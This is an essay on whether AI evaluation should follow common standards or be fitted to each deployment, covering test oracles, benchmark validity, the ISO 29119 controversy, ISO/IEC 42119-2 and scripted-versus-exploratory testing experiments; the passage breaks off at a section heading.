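# Whether AI evaluation should be standardised or fitted to each deployment context

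## What can be standardised in an evaluation, and what context-driven testing means

AI evaluation means finding out what an AI system does, how well it does it and what harm it may cause. Companies evaluate systems before selling or buying them, researchers evaluate systems to compare them, and some laws now require evaluation. Evaluators have to choose whether to start from a common standard, so that every system goes through much the same evaluation, or to design the evaluation around the deployment context, meaning the users, tasks, workflow, incentives and rules that surround the system's use.

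Software testers have argued for decades over whether to standardise testing or fit it to each project. Standards-driven testers start from an agreed general description of good testing and adapt it to the project. Context-driven testers start from the project and the people it serves, and choose their aims, methods and records to suit. The two groups sometimes end up running the same tests.

### Tests, oracles and benchmarks

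*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a software test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the output, and the oracle, which is whatever a tester uses to decide whether the output is right. Its example is a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. The tester enters 1900 and the function returns "false". That is correct, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, but the tester has to get this rule from somewhere. The rule is easy to find for leap years, but most real programs have what testers call the oracle problem: nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand is laborious.

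Testers can partly get round this problem. They can check a condition that every right answer must meet, for instance that any year the function reports as a leap year is divisible by 4. They can also run a second program that does the same job and investigate every disagreement. Each method misses some faults. A function that wrongly called 1900 a leap year would pass the divisible-by-4 check. An oracle that takes the program's present behaviour as correct will catch later changes, but never a fault already present. Mughal and Bilal therefore suggest asking what could be cited to defend the verdict of any oracle that involves a language model. In just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed, the oracle had no specification on which to base its verdict.

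People can also disagree about what correct behaviour is. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the common assumption that a software system has a single true oracle, because one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's. If users in two places want different things from the same program, a single oracle will be wrong for at least one group.

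The most familiar test in AI is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that people use to compare systems. The oracle is usually an answer key, but for open-ended answers it may be a marking guide that a person or another language model applies. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school maths word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches the key exactly.

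Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) distinguishes accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions, which can be counted directly, from "mathematical reasoning", which needs a definition and indirect evidence. Even if every answer is marked correctly, the total score may be a poor measure of reasoning. Bean and colleagues found some weakness of this kind in almost all the benchmarks they reviewed. External validity, a related property, is the degree to which results under test conditions hold in the real world.

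### Five things a standard can fix

Calls to standardise evaluation can refer to at least five different things, and a person can sensibly favour standardising only some of them.

Vocabulary is one thing that can be standardised. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, writing on behalf of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for what others call a "benchmark". It also has to explain that its term "capability elicitation", the work of getting a model to show what it can do, means the same as "performance optimisation" in documents from the US standards agency NIST. Some distinctions between terms bear directly on context. In NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), verification means checking a system against the specification its developers worked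 to, while validation means checking it against the needs of a particular use. A supplier can therefore verify a system without knowing anything about the customer, but has to know what the customer needs in order to validate it.

A standard can also fix the steps evaluators follow and what they record. NIST's proposed outline covers terms, concepts and process, but does not prescribe particular methods because the field is moving too fast. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) similarly sets out four common stages through which each organisation builds its own assessment. (TEVV is NIST's abbreviation for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments of the most advanced systems increasingly need to disclose, including the system tested, its access to tools, the resources available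 and the checks on the results. Members of the International Network agreed that evaluations should be transparent and in principle repeatable, but reached no consensus on how flexible a report template should be, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

Standardising test content and setup means giving every system the same questions, prompts, tools, software and limits. The International Network wants evaluators always to mark all outputs by the same criteria, but to decide how to obtain those outputs according to what they want to learn. Evaluators who want to know which model handles a given prompt best should keep it constant, while those who want to know the best each model can do may need to use different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly.

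The pass mark, the result a system must reach to be accepted, can also be standardised. Buyers can use the same test and still disagree about what score is good enough. One technical specification on AI quality from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC deliberately leaves the pass mark open, because exact metrics and thresholds vary with the nature of each system, according to its summary on the AI Standards Hub. A regulator could instead set a maximum error rate and let developers choose how to show that they meet it.

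Finally, a standard can govern the assessor's competence, access and independence. It can require certain qualifications, entitle the assessor to see internal logs and interview staff, and exclude anyone with a financial interest in the result. None of this determines which tests the assessor runs. Someone who distrusts standard tests might reasonably want strict rules of this kind, because the choice of assessor matters more when an evaluation relies more on judgement.

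### The seven principles

The context-driven position took its public form in 2001, when Kaner, Bach and Pettichord, in *Lessons Learned in Software Testing*, published seven principles. In paraphrase:

1. How much a practice is worth depends on where one uses it.
2. Some practices are good in a given context, and none is best in general.
3. The most important part of a project's context is the people who work on it together.
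4. Projects often develop in ways nobody could have predicted.
5. A product exists to solve a problem, and if the problem remains, the product does not work.
6. Testing software well is difficult intellectual work.
7. Testers can do the right things at the right times only by using judgement and skill, in cooperation with others, from the start of a project to its end.

If a program works only when it solves the problem it was built for, it can match its specification in every detail and still not work. A tester whose only oracle is the specification can therefore miss the most serious failures.

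Kaner and his co-authors illustrate the principles with two projects. One team is writing control software for an aircraft. Correct behaviour is a technical and mathematical matter, US aviation regulations apply, and anything the team does or omits could become evidence in a lawsuit twenty years later. The other is building a word processor for use over the web. Its correct behaviour is whatever wins over a huge number of Microsoft Word users who cannot say what they want, almost no regulation applies, and the product will have succeeded or failed within twenty months. They conclude that testing practices suited to the aircraft would fail on the word processor, and that it would be criminally negligent to test the aircraft software the way one would test the word processor.

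Context-driven testing can be formal. On the aircraft project, context-driven testers would follow the regulations and document everything. In their commentary on *The Seven Basic Principles of the Context-Driven School*, Kaner and Bach write that extensively documented tests are no less context-driven when they fit the project's plan. The approach also doesn't require new tests each time. When a reader described how he would test a pen, Kaner replied, under his post *What is context-driven testing?*, that the tester might mainly use an existing set of tests for the pen if it was well designed. In the same discussion, the tester Michael Bolton distinguished the approach from exploratory testing, in which a tester simultaneously learns about a product, designs tests and runs them.

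Context-driven testing does require someone to ask what the testing is for. Bach and Kaner (2002), in *Developing Your Testing Approach*, list missions that different test groups may have, such as finding as many defects as possible, blocking a premature release, conforming to regulations, reducing the cost of customer support, or finding safe ways to use a product in spite of its bugs. A group looking for safe ways to use a product would waste most of its time if it ran tests suited to finding as many defects as possible. Every test in their scheme involves choices about what to cover, which problems to look for, how to tell a pass from a failure, how to carry out the work and who should do it.

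### Five attitudes to context

Nearly every tester claims to take context into account, so Kaner and Bach distinguish their context-driven approach from four others. The closest is context-aware testing, in which the tester starts with best practice or a standard and then adjusts it for the project. Their example is IEEE Standard 829, which describes what good test documentation generally looks like and encourages testers to modify it. A context-driven tester starts with what the stakeholders need and may then consult the standard for ideas. On many projects the two approaches would probably produce similar documents. They are likely to differ on items nobody has a strong view about, which tend to be included only when the tester starts with the standard.

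Context-oblivious testers don't consider whether their practices match the problem. Kaner and Bach associate this with beginners and with people who copy what others do. Context-imperial testers insist on changing the project to fit their own idea of professional practice, for example by demanding detailed specifications before they test anything.

Context-specific testing suits one setting very well but has no room for adjustment if the setting changes. A tester who has only worked on military software may test it just as a context-driven tester would, without knowing how different good testing looks elsewhere. Similarly, a hospital might use its own patient records to build a test for a system that sorts emergency cases, then run that test unchanged for three years while its patients, staff habits and software all change. The test is context-specific because it was made for that hospital,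 but it is not context-driven, because nobody adapts it when the hospital changes. AI evaluations can become outdated quickly. NIST describes their results as time-bound because an AI system's environment can change and some systems keep learning while in use.

The labels come from one side of the dispute, and probably nobody would call themselves context-imperial. But Kaner and Bach grant that reasonable people can favour standards-driven testing. They claim only that it has a different starting point from context-driven testing, even when its supporters stress tailoring. By 2012 the founders had split. Kaner wrote that year that a single context-driven school no longer existed, if it ever had, and that he preferred to call context-driven testing an approach. He still thought controversy between schools was useful, but warned that polarisation would stop testers learning from each other.

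### The case for each side

The first argument for standards is that they make results easier to compare. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered roughly 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. At least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the run was missing from 96.5% of entries. A buyer looking at two such scores cannot tell whether the systems differ or only the test setups. Common tests and records would let the buyer compare systems and let a third party repeat the work and catch mistakes.

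Standards also set a minimum for careless suppliers. A supplier who is free to design its own test can design one that its product will pass, and a mediocre common test may well be better than that. Standard tests also cost less, since one group builds the test and thousands use it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) argues for fitting evaluation to its setting, but also observes that many organisations adopting AI have no dedicated capacity to evaluate it and rely on whatever tools are available. Without a standard test, a small firm may do no testing at all.

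The first argument for fitted evaluation is that it can address what the people involved in a deployment want to know. Holmes and colleagues discuss the example of a publicly owned rail operator that wants an AI tool to rank applicants for safety-critical control-room jobs, with a chatbot that recruiters can question about the candidates. The people involved want to know whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework, whether employees will come to depend on it and lose skills, whether it shifts liability onto frontline workers, and who benefits and who bears new risks. They cannot learn any of this from an accuracy score for the ranking model. Much of the tool's effect depends on how recruiters interpret the list, and recruiters short of time may simply take the names at the top.

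A second strength is finding faults nobody foresaw. Tests written in advance cover the problems their writers thought of, while a tester who is free to pursue an odd result may find others. All oracles are fallible, as Kaner and Bach put it, so a product can pass a test while failing in ways nobody was monitoring. Fitted evaluation can also adapt as the product and its users change. A fixed public benchmark may lose value over time even if its questions remain good, because, as the International Network notes, systems trained on its contents may score higher than they would on unseen material.

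The arguments for standardised and context-driven testing are largely compatible because they concern different parts of an evaluation. Holmes and colleagues themselves propose a repeatable process in which evaluators collect concerns through interviews, workshops and documents, then write a brief that links each concern to a defined property and to observable signs of it. Every organisation follows the same process with its own content. Test content is harder to reconcile, because time spent on shared questions leaves less for the questions a particular deployment raises. How much a particular buyer can learn from a shared test depends a good deal on how its publisher reports the results.

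### Reweighting a shared test

A hypothetical system handles 99% of ordinary cases correctly and 79% of hard ones. In a shared test, 20% of the cases are hard, so the overall score is 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 79 = 95%. A buyer deploys the system where 70% of the cases are hard, and its accuracy there is 0.3 × 99 + 0.7 × 79 = 85%. The error rate triples from 5% to 15%, although the system's accuracy on each kind of case has not changed.

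The change of mix can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival system handles 96% of ordinary cases and 86% of hard ones.

| | Hard cases | First system | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test | 20% | 95% | 94% |
| Deployment | 70% | 85% | 89% |

A buyer who goes by the overall score picks the first system, which is the worse one for this deployment.

If the test's publisher reports results by category, the buyer can avoid the mistake without running any tests. The buyer multiplies the accuracy in each category by that category's share of their own cases, then adds up the products. Reuel and colleagues recommend records that make calculations like this possible. They object to reporting only a model, benchmark and score, and trace each score to the subcategory and scoring rule behind it. A common record format can therefore serve people whose needs differ from those of the test's designers.

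Reweighting works only if the buyer knows the mix of cases in the deployment and the hard cases there are hard in the same way as those in the test. It also makes the result less precise. In a shared test of 1,000 cases, only 200 are hard, and reweighting gives those 200 most of the weight. The standard error, a measure of how much the figure is likely to vary with the random choice of cases, rises from about 0.6 to about 2 percentage points.

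None of this helps if the test contains no hard cases. The system then scores 99%, and the buyer, who knows that 70% of the deployment's cases are hard, has no hard-case accuracy to put in the calculation. Accuracy in use could be anything from 29.7%, if the system fails every hard case, to 99.7%, if it fails none. Bean and colleagues give a real example of such a gap. Some benchmarks reuse questions from mathematics exams that forbid calculators, so the examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Scores on those questions would not predict how a language model does with larger numbers, where such models struggle. A buyer whose work involves large numbers would have to notice that the benchmark left them out, then collect suitable cases and run the system on them.

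## The ISO 29119 dispute and the standard's extension to AI

In 2013 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, together with the engineers' association IEEE, published the first parts of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a set of software testing standards intended for any organisation and any kind of software. Within a year, context-driven testers started a petition to stop it. ISO carried on, and in November 2025 ISO and IEC published a specification that requires testers of AI systems to follow 29119's processes and produce its documents. Most of the objections from 2014 therefore apply to AI testing too.

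### What the standard contains

Software testers already had standards before ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119. Reid (2013), in *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 The New International Software Testing Standards*, matched three parts of the new standard to older ones: the vocabulary to the British standard BS 7925-1, the test techniques to BS 7925-2, and the documentation to IEEE 829. Stuart Reid convened the ISO working group that wrote 29119 and worked for the consultancy Testing Solutions Group. His reasons for a new standard were that existing definitions and processes conflicted, the older standards left gaps, and buyers of testing did not know what good practice looked like.

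Commercial certification for testers existed before ISO 29119. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) sets syllabuses, and firms around the world sell courses based on them. Some context-driven testers had already campaigned against certification for years, which partly explains why the dispute over the standard became so heated.

The standard has five main parts:

1. Part 1 defines concepts and vocabulary.
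2. Part 2 describes test processes at three levels. An organisation sets a general policy, managers plan and monitor the testing of each project, and testers design tests, set up an environment, run the tests and report incidents.
3. Part 3 sets out the documents that these processes produce, with examples.
4. Part 4 describes techniques for designing tests and ways to measure how much the tests cover.
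5. Part 5 deals with keyword-driven testing, in which testers build automated tests out of named actions such as "log in".

Most of the dispute concerned parts 2 and 3. In Reid's outline of the planning process, managers begin by understanding the context. They then identify and estimate risks, decide how to treat them, design a test strategy, work out staffing and a schedule, and get stakeholders to agree to the plan. Context-driven testers also begin with the context, but they would not commit in advance to the remaining steps or the documents those steps produce.

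### Full and tailored conformance

An organisation can claim full conformance if it meets all of the standard's requirements. If it meets only some, it can claim tailored conformance, provided it justifies its selection. Part 3 illustrates each option with an example company, and the University of Edinburgh's *ISO 29119-3*, a set of course slides, covers both.

Traditional Ltd, the fully conforming company, is a small firm that makes analysis equipment for farmers. It uses a waterfall process, finishing each stage of development before starting the next. Its example project is the PC software for a device that measures fertiliser components in soil samples. A wrong reading may lead a farmer to apply too much or too little fertiliser. The firm therefore has to follow an international standard that requires solid test planning, reporting and traceability, and lasting evidence that the product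 behaved correctly under test.

The other company uses agile development, working in short cycles and expecting its requirements to change. It claims tailored conformance and decides what to include based on risk. Its test plan is spread across story cards, the short descriptions of features that agile teams work from. Each week the team reports its status on its wiki, for example that eight stories are done and two are still open. The team may call a story done only when it has no fatal or severe defects, and any lesser defects become new stories. Before a release, the team must finish all high-risk stories, and the product owner, who represents the customer's interests, must accept the remaining risks.

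The agile company's team would therefore probably have produced much of its paperwork anyway. This is the best evidence that 29119 does not force every project to work the same way. However, tailoring the standard takes time. According to Michael Bolton, on his site DevelopSense, colleagues who went through the standard counted over 100 points at which an organisation must state whether it will follow the text or deviate from it. At ten minutes each, these decisions would take about 17 hours. A small team with a single short project might notice that time more than a company that makes the decisions once and reuses them.

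### The petition

The petition grew out of James Christie's talk "Standards: Promoting Quality or Restricting Competition?" at the CAST 2014 testing conference. Christie was a tester and former auditor. ISO's rules require consensus, so some attendees proposed a petition to show that skilled testers had not reached a consensus. The International Society for Software Testing led the petition. Parts 1 to 3 of the standard had been on sale since September 2013, and Bolton admitted in DevelopSense's *Frequently-Asked Questions About the 29119 Controversy* that nobody really expected to stop it. He wanted a public record of opposition that testers could point to if a lawyer or auditor asked why they hadn't followed an internationally agreed standard.

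The signatories objected for different reasons. Quality Intelligence's *Signing the ISO 29119 Petition and the Tester's Manifesto* (2014) did not object to the idea of a testing standard, but argued that 29119 was really a standard for documents. Bolton welcomed standards for things that have to fit together, such as screws, phone chargers and communication protocols, but opposed them for skilled intellectual work. Bach thought testers disagreed too deeply for any standard to be possible yet.

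The tone was often bad on both sides. The trade magazine Professional Tester headlined its report *Book burners threaten (old) new testing standard* (2014), although its staff also feared that too many committees had "badly mauled" the text. Bach called the standard a "depraved attempt" to grab power. Anne Mette Hass, who edited part 3, replied to Bolton that nobody had set out to harm anyone and that she found the "war" sad.

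### Whether testers had reached a consensus

ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from "any important part of the concerned interests". Christie quoted this definition in a comment on Bach's post *How Not to Standardize Testing (ISO 29119)* (2014). Bach argued that context-driven testers were obviously an important part. They had two organisations and several major conferences, and he had debated Reid on stage more than once, so the working group could not claim to be unaware of them. In his view, the group had obtained agreement by leaving out the people who disagreed. He added that those who wanted to standardise testing bore the burden of proof, and that critics had no duty to improve the group's draft.

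In *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 Faces Objections*, Andrew Banks replied that the petitioners would have achieved more by working through their national standards bodies. He sat on the British panel that followed the working group's progress. Reid's slides partly support him. They list 25 countries and territories whose representatives attended meetings, report thousands of comments on the drafts, and invite readers to join the working group or a national panel.

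Joining was expensive, though. Bolton pointed out on DevelopSense that members of the international group had to give up six days of paid work twice a year and pay for their own travel to places such as Seoul, Hyderabad and Wellington, and he asked how many independent testers could afford that. He argued that a determined majority in the local groups could wait until objectors gave up. He also knew of people who had joined the ISTQB's certification work in good faith and left after the organisers repeatedly rejected or ignored their contributions.

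Banks showed that independent testers could take part, and Bolton gave good reasons why few would. But wider participation might not have satisfied Bach. He wrote that his side would never agree to a simplistic standard made of templates, so if ISO had needed their agreement, it could not have published anything much like 29119. In effect, he was claiming a veto. Whether he was entitled to one depends on how important a part of the profession the context-driven testers were. His evidence was that tens of thousands of people had watched his lectures or bought his books. That indicates a large audience, but many of those people may have been happy with a standard as well.

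### Who profits from a standard

Christie's talk introduced the petitioners to the economists' term "rent-seeking", which means using political power or rules to obtain wealth without creating any. Bolton applied the term to 29119, arguing that a long and opaque standard makes organisations afraid of failing to comply, so they pay for training, certificates and consultants. The consultancies whose staff wrote the standard are well placed to sell all three. Another signatory made much the same argument in TechWell's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love ISO 29119* (2014), without accusing anybody of bad intentions. An industry of compliance and training tends to grow up around a standard that is complex and expensive to access, whatever its authors intended. The documents then available cost around £120 to download, according to Bloor's *A storm about testing* (2014).

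In September 2014, Reid responded that big business had not driven the standard. His reason was that the seven editors who did most of the work came from a government department, a charity, two small testing consultancies, a mid-size one and a university, and one was semi-retired. He also said the standard had no link with ISTQB certification.

Bolton then checked the affiliations and published the results on DevelopSense. The editor from the charity had appeared on the working group's own list only days earlier as an employee of Mindtree, which sold consulting on 29119. Bolton counted six of nine core members with ties to consultancies, including Reid, whose employer offered to help companies "make the switch" to the standard. Reid was also a past president of ISTQB, and Hass had written that 29119 "is based on the ISTQB syllabi". Bolton added that he objected to a handful of consultancies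 setting terms for a market in which they sold services, and that the size of the firms had never been his concern.

Bolton clearly had the better of this exchange on the facts, but it is less clear what follows from them. People who know enough about testing to write a standard mostly earn their living from testing, and so did the critics. Bach and Bolton teach a rival method, Rapid Software Testing, and Banks dismissed the objections as serving the petitioners' vested interests. Bolton answered that he could make a lot of money from 29119 too, since clients would need help to do good testing under it. These financial interests are a reason to ask for evidence that the standard improves testing, but they don't show that it fails to.

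### Documents and testing

Bolton's main practical objection was what he called goal displacement, where an organisation puts its effort into showing compliance with the standard instead of finding out whether its product works. The first three parts alone ran to 64, 68 and 138 pages, and unnecessary documents take up time that testers could spend looking for problems. He gave the examples of medical devices and aircraft, where testers already have their own standards, many of which he considered concise and well written. As a frequent flyer, he wanted those testers to investigate the software rather than fill in more forms. Christie, whom InfoQ's *Reaction to Proposed Software Testing Standard* quoted at length, similarly thought that 29119 demanded heavy documentation in advance and that most of this work would be wasted.

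Banks could not follow this reasoning. He argued that any formal testing needs a specification, test cases and recorded results, and that without documents nobody can use those results as evidence. If a tester explores a product for a week and reports only that it seems fine, the customer cannot find out what the tester looked at, and a second tester cannot repeat the work.

The argument for documentation does not quite answer Bolton, who said repeatedly that he opposed only excessive documentation. He and Banks both wanted records but disagreed about who should decide which ones to keep. Banks also wrote that nothing in 29119 prevents other methods, but that a formal testing environment is no place for experiment. A manager who agreed with him about experiment could easily follow the standard as rigidly as Bolton feared, even though its text permits tailoring. For AI evaluation, too little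 documentation looks like the more pressing problem now, since nearly all the published results that Reuel and colleagues collected lacked a setting needed to repeat the run.

In 2014 neither side had much evidence about how ISO 29119 affects the quality of testing, which would have helped to settle the argument. One of Reid's 2013 slides lists "no evidence of efficacy" among the things most likely to stop the standard, along with fear of change, cost of use, complexity and lack of inclusiveness. Bolton took this as an admission that nobody had tested the standard in the field. That may be too strong, because the list mixes weaknesses that Reid might have conceded with attitudes he evidently disapproved of, such as "not invented here" syndrome. But the slides contain no evidence of efficacy either, and they end with an invitation to try the standard on a project. Parts 1 to 3 came out in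 September 2013, and it is odd for professional testers to release a standard without presenting evidence that it works. The critics produced no measurements showing that teams using 29119 found fewer faults. Researchers have measured defect detection under scripted and exploratory testing in controlled experiments, which bear on part of the question.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

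Supporters of 29119 often replied that nobody had to use it. Reid's slides describe standards as guidelines that "are not compulsory unless mandated by an individual or an organization". Banks observed that the IEEE and British standards that 29119 replaced had existed for many years without becoming mandatory.

Bolton thought this answer disingenuous. He quoted NIST's explanation that the difference between voluntary and mandatory standards may disappear once a government refers to a voluntary one in its regulations. A regulator who knows little about testing but has to require something can cite a standard because it is presented as internationally agreed, even if its writers never lobbied for this and the regulator hasn't read the whole text.

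Christie expected contracts to have the same effect. Buyers and their lawyers would demand compliance, and companies that would otherwise have ignored the standard would adopt it to win the business. One tester who commented on Bach's post already had clients who insisted on compliance with standards they had never read. These clients knew that an international standard existed and didn't want to admit they were unsure what they needed. A standard can also matter after something goes wrong, if a lawyer asks why the company did not follow it. Reid's slides present some of this as an advantage. The slide about who should apply 29119 ends with the question "Can you afford not to?", and the slides also list contracts and compliance schemes among the uses of standards, and "safety" from liability among the benefits to manufacturers.

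Some of the sceptics did not support 29119. One reader told Bolton that in a 16-year career no auditor had asked about any of the earlier standards that touched on testing, and that the question would be trivial to answer anyway. Bolton asked how much of that career the reader had spent in banks, government or large drug companies, where standards matter more. Neither had figures. The NIST passage shows that the mechanism is real in general, but people could only predict whether it would operate for 29119.

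### Revisions and the agile guidance

ISO issued new editions of parts 2 and 4 in 2021 and of part 1 in 2022. The new editions replaced the 2013 term "organizational test strategy" with "organizational test practices". The newer vocabulary defines a test practice as a conceptual framework that can support any of the test processes, and gives exploratory testing as an example.

The critics had complained that 29119 paid only lip service to agile development, and in 2021 the working group published a separate guide to the subject. The guide (ISO, 2021) matches about sixty agile practices to the processes in part 2. For instance, it treats writing acceptance criteria, the conditions a feature must meet before the team can call it done, as part of creating a "test model". It states that part 2 supports both scripted and unscripted testing. It also acknowledges that agile teams will usually write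 test policies and plans in much less detail, and sometimes in a different format.

This answers a good part of the complaint about documents, at least for a team whose customer or auditor has read the guide. It doesn't change the standard's basic design, since agile teams still have to relate their work to processes and outputs that somebody else has defined. The guide concedes that one agile idea, "amplify learning", has no specific counterpart in the standard. The idea is that a team should learn by trial and error and accept failure as part of the process, and the guide suggests that teams can support it by going through the test processes repeatedly. Context-driven testers would probably regard the lack of a counterpart as a large omission, because they think testing is mostly learning about the product.

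### The specification for AI

The ISO/IEC committees for software engineering and AI jointly prepared the specification for AI, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Overview of testing AI systems* (ISO, 2025). It explains how to apply 29119 to AI and adds some material of its own. Parts 2 and 3 of 29119 are "normative references", which means that some or all of their content counts as requirements of the new document. Testers "shall" test AI systems in accordance with part 2 and "shall" document the testing in accordance with part 3. ISO uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Since 29119 allows tailored conformance, AI testers can presumably tailor as well.

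The specification follows a risk-based approach, in which testers start from what could go wrong with the system and choose tests to match. In a hypothetical case, a bank trains a model to predict which loan applicants will repay. People under 25 make up 15% of its applicants but only 3% of the people in its training records.

The bank begins by looking for risks. ISO suggests going through the parts of the system, including its model, data, inputs and outputs, or using checklists of quality characteristics. Under "data", the staff notice the shortage of young borrowers and record the risk that the model will misjudge young applicants more often than older ones. That would count as bias, which ISO defines as a systematic difference in how a system treats certain people or groups compared with others. The staff then estimate how likely and how serious the problem would be, combine the two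 into a level of exposure, and rank the risk against the others.

Next they choose tests. To the usual levels of software testing, from single units of code up to the complete system, ISO adds two for AI. Data quality testing examines the data behind the model, and model testing examines the model itself. Both typically come after unit testing and before integration testing, in which testers check that the components work together. For the loan model, the two levels could involve:

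| | Data quality testing | Model testing |
|---|---|---|
| Test type | Data representativeness testing | Comparison of error rates between age groups |
| What testers do | Compare the ages in the training records with those of real applicants | Run the model on records that it has not seen |
| Result | 3% under 25, against 15% | 15% errors for under-25s, 5% for everyone else |

For the model test, the bank could use equivalence partitioning. Testers divide the possible inputs into groups they expect the system to handle the same way, then test examples from each group. Coverage is the share of groups they have tested. If the bank divides its applicants into five age bands and tests four, its coverage is 80%.

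The bank keeps its records in the form that part 3 of ISO 29119 describes. The test plan contains the list of risks and the strategy for testing them. The completion report summarises the tests, any departures from the plan and the risks that remain. ISO also says it is essential to repeat the model tests periodically once the system is in use. Repeating them could reveal a change in the applicants or in the model's behaviour.

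The process revealed a problem that the bank could easily have missed, because the overall error rate is only 6.5% (0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 15). The bank can largely decide for itself what to do next. The full text of the standard costs 159 Swiss francs (ISO, 2025). The clauses available for free set no maximum difference between groups and no minimum number of young borrowers for the test, and they do not require the bank to look at age rather than, for example, postcode. They require model testing to show that the model performs "acceptably within the intended context of use", but do not define what is acceptable.

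One bank might collect more data and retrain its model until the gap fell below two percentage points. Another might record the ten-point gap as a remaining risk, have a manager accept it, and launch. Going by the freely available clauses, both banks could claim to have followed the specification, since ISO lists acceptance as one way to treat a risk. The second bank might still run into trouble with discrimination law.

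42119-2 mainly standardises vocabulary, steps and records. It leaves most of the test content and the pass mark to the people running the project, which gives them much more freedom than the petitioners' language suggests. That freedom is useful to a tester who knows the deployment well. It also means that a buyer who knows only that a supplier conforms to 42119-2 knows how the supplier organised its testing, but very little about how good the system is.

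Another weakness of the approach is that it starts from a list of risks. If nobody at the bank had thought about age, none of the later steps would have made them test for it. The specification does allow unscripted testing, so a bank could set aside some hours for testers to try unusual applications and follow up anything odd, but that would be up to its staff.

### The parts still in preparation

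Part 2 is only an overview. Its introduction describes three further parts, including the two that deal most directly with the language models now in wide use. As of mid-2026, their catalogue entries listed all three as still in preparation.

Part 3, which has come furthest, covers verification and validation analysis, including formal methods (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), simulation and evaluation. ISO referred the first final draft back to the committee in October 2025 (ISO, 2025) and registered a second for formal approval on 6 February 2026 (ISO, 2026). The American National Standards Institute's shop still listed the second as a final draft in August 2026.

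Part 7 will give guidance on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or behave harmfully. The project began on 15 April 2025, and the German standards body DIN's project page, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* (2025), still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026. Part 7's methods for planning and carrying out red teaming will follow 29119's processes, according to the scope that ISO (2025) registered. This could be an awkward fit because red teamers often succeed by trying things that nobody planned, although a plan can still specify who takes part, what they may attack and what they must record.

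Part 8 covers systems that generate text from written prompts. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reported that Singapore had proposed the standard, which focuses on benchmarking and red teaming, for discussion at a meeting of the ISO/IEC committee on AI in April 2026. In June ISO listed it as a newly registered project, though a working group had already prepared a draft. It is due to contain requirements as well as guidance, and to cover how testers should analyse and interpret results. An organisation that wants to test a chatbot under the 42119 series today can therefore use the general process in part 2 but has to find specific methods elsewhere.

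### Whether regulators have made it binding

ISO recognises that regulators may cite its standards. On the cover of the final draft of 42119-2, ISO (2025) reminded the national bodies voting on it that they may sometimes have to judge drafts by their "potential to become standards to which reference may be made in national regulations". This wording is routine, so it doesn't show that anyone had plans for this specification in particular. But it does support Bolton's general point, because it shows that the people who approve a voluntary standard know it may not stay voluntary.

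So far, though, the prediction does not seem to have come true for AI. The Estonian standards body's catalogue lists "None" under related directives and regulations for ISO's 2025 specification. One national catalogue is weak evidence about the rest of the world, and regulators have had little time to cite a specification published in November 2025. The standards that carry legal weight under the EU's AI Act are harmonised European standards, and nothing indicates that 42119-2 is one.

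The petitioners' commercial prediction has held up somewhat better. In January 2026, *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), from the certification company SGS, called the specification "groundbreaking" and the start of a new era for AI testing and assurance. This is marketing, and it shows only that at least one certification company expects to make money from the series. It is harder to find out how many buyers have written 42119-2 into their contracts, the route Christie worried about, because most contracts are private.

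Bolton's scenario is easier to bring about because 42119-2 cites 29119. A regulator looking for an AI testing standard would probably pick 42119-2 because it has AI in its title. Citing it would also oblige companies to follow parts 2 and 3 of 29119, and the regulator might do so without having read either. The burden on companies would depend mostly on whether the regulator accepted tailored conformance, and a regulator who was unsure about testing might feel safer asking for full conformance.

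## Experiments comparing scripted and exploratory testing

Three controlled experiments have compared exploratory testing with scripted testing, in which testers run test cases written in advance. They are relevant to Bolton's complaint about unnecessary documents because they measured how many defects people found with and without written test cases. None of them tested ISO 29119, which permits both approaches.

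All three experiments used jEdit, an open-source text editor. It already had real defects, and the researchers planted more. The testers knew roughly how a text editor should behave and could check the details in the user's guide.

### The 2007 experiment

Juha Itkonen, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius ran the first experiment with 79 software engineering students in Finland. Each student tested jEdit in two 90-minute sessions, one scripted and one exploratory, with different features in each. The students wrote their own test cases before the scripted session, which took them seven hours on average.

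In his doctoral dissertation, *Empirical studies on exploratory software testing*, Itkonen (2011) reports that students found an average of 7.04 defects each in the exploratory session and 6.37 in the scripted one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers graded each defect's difficulty by how many actions or inputs a tester had to combine to trigger it. Exploratory testing produced slightly more defect reports at every level, including the hardest (20 against 15).

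Scripted testing produced 212 reports of severe or critical defects and exploratory testing produced 204, so exploratory testing's overall lead came entirely from less serious defects. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The clearest difference was in false reports, meaning reports that were duplicates, made no sense or described nonexistent defects. Students averaged 2.08 in the scripted session and 1.03 in the exploratory one.

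### The replication without a time limit

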